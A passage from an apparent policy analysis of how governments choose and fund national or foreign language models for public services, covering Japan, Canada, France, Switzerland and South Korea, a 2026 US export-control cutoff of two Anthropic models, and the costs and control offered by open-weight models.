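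A domestic hosting requirement can limit an agency's choice of foreign models. *Can You Actually Run an LLM Inside Japan?* (Hamamoto, 2026) used cloud companies' documents to show that newer models are less likely to be processed only in Japan. Requests to a model "available" in Tokyo may still be processed elsewhere. An agency that insists on domestic processing may therefore have to use an older model.

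### Canada's Cohere and Europe's Mistral

Canada supports its main LLM developer without requiring departments to use its models. In December 2024 the federal government committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere get computing power, and in August 2025 it signed a memorandum with Cohere on using the company's technology in the public service. Cohere can install its models on a customer's own servers, which addresses some concerns about data. But Canada's AI Answers service ran on GPT-4.1, an American model hosted in Canada.

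That choice fits Canada's official definition of digital sovereignty, which Moynihan quotes. The definition is about being able to make independent decisions "regardless of where technologies are developed, hosted, or supported". The Canadian government considers complete digital autonomy impossible because systems are interconnected. On this view, a department can use a foreign model and keep its independence if it can switch to another.

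France has gone further with Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models. The French public employment service has used Mistral's technology to build tools for its advisers, and the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement in January 2026 to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. In November 2025, France and Germany announced plans to work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration. For Germany, this is a preference for a European supplier rather than a German one.

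Mistral is also easier to justify on quality than most domestic favourites. Mistral Large 3 did well in both European teams' tests, so an agency could choose it for some tasks without considering its nationality.

### National models with few public services

Switzerland's Apertus is closer to public infrastructure than to a commercial product. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). They trained the model on text in more than a thousand languages and published its weights, training data and methods. Anyone can run Apertus, but Swiss agencies are not required to use it.

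Japan also pays for an open model, through the LLM-jp project at the National Institute of Informatics. In Kurohashi (2026), *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告*, the institute's director says the project aims to build open research infrastructure, train specialists and help Japan develop AI independently. The project had 149 people in July 2026, including 60 research assistants. Achieving those aims could justify the spending even if no ministry used the model.

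South Korea runs a competition instead. Its science ministry chose five teams in August 2025, gave them computing power and data, and planned to eliminate some at each stage. The ministry wanted models that reached at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including one led by Naver, the country's largest search company. Naver had used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, so the ministry ruled its model was not independent enough. Under that rule, South Korea would also have had to reject the Llama-based model that Japan selected.

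No large public chatbot appears to run on Apertus or LLM-jp, and in its early rounds Korea chose developers to fund, not a supplier for a particular service. Funding a model is a separate decision from finding a use for it, and governments have made much more progress on funding.

### The cut-off in June 2026

Until 2026, the risk of Washington cutting off an AI model was mostly hypothetical. On 13 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on both models, citing national security. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department had given permission and that Anthropic was expected to reactivate them.

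The two reports are 18 days apart. If the Household Benefits Administration's chatbot had used only Fable 5, about 250,000 questions would have gone unanswered or gone to the helpline in that time.

This is strong evidence that a government can suddenly make a commercial model unavailable, but weaker evidence for buying domestic models, because American customers lost access too. Hosting the model abroad would not have helped customers who still needed Anthropic's permission to use it. The damage to public services was probably small, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only on 9 June and the controls covered two models, neither of which was on Gennai's list at the end of May.

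An agency can protect itself against being cut off by any country, including its own, by keeping a second model ready, preferably from a developer in another country or with weights it has already downloaded. *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the ability to swap models as a baseline requirement of the guideline, which took effect on 1 September.

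### What nationality costs, and what open weights can replace

A domestic model may cost less than the best foreign one and still be a bad deal if it makes more mistakes. If the benefits agency accepted a model two percentage points less accurate because it preferred local suppliers, its chatbot would give 100,000 more wrong answers a year.

Developers' own comparisons are little help in estimating that gap. Kurohashi reports in *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発* that the larger LLM-jp-4 model scored 7.82 on a Japanese conversation test, ahead of GPT-4o at 7.29. That is impressive for a small open model, but GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and GPT-6 Astra is a much harder rival. No public test appears to compare Gennai's Japanese models with the best models of late 2026. The Japanese models' prices from April 2027 are also unpublished, so nobody outside the agency can yet say what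 the preference will cost.

An agency can get much of the same control from a foreign model if its weights are open. Once it downloads the model, it can keep its data in the country, freeze the version it tested, and continue using that version if the developer's government cuts off new releases. It can also choose from every open model in the world, not just the few made domestically. The case for open weights is strong for small countries, which are unlikely to match the leading developers' spending.

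Supporters of national models can answer that a frozen model becomes outdated. If foreign developers stopped publishing weights, a country without its own specialists would have no newer model to replace it, and would still need foreign chips to run the old one. The agency also can't easily find a weakness that training left in the weights. These are good reasons to maintain some research capacity, as Switzerland and LLM-jp do, but they don't require a benefits office to use the models that research produces.

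Running an open model also has a high fixed cost. An agency that rents a server with eight AI chips, at an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, would pay about $210,000 a year, or $420,000 with a second server as backup, before paying anyone to maintain them. At half the list price assumed earlier, tokens for the same chatbot would cost $100,000. If the two servers could handle the traffic of five similar agencies, each agency would pay about $84,000 to share them.
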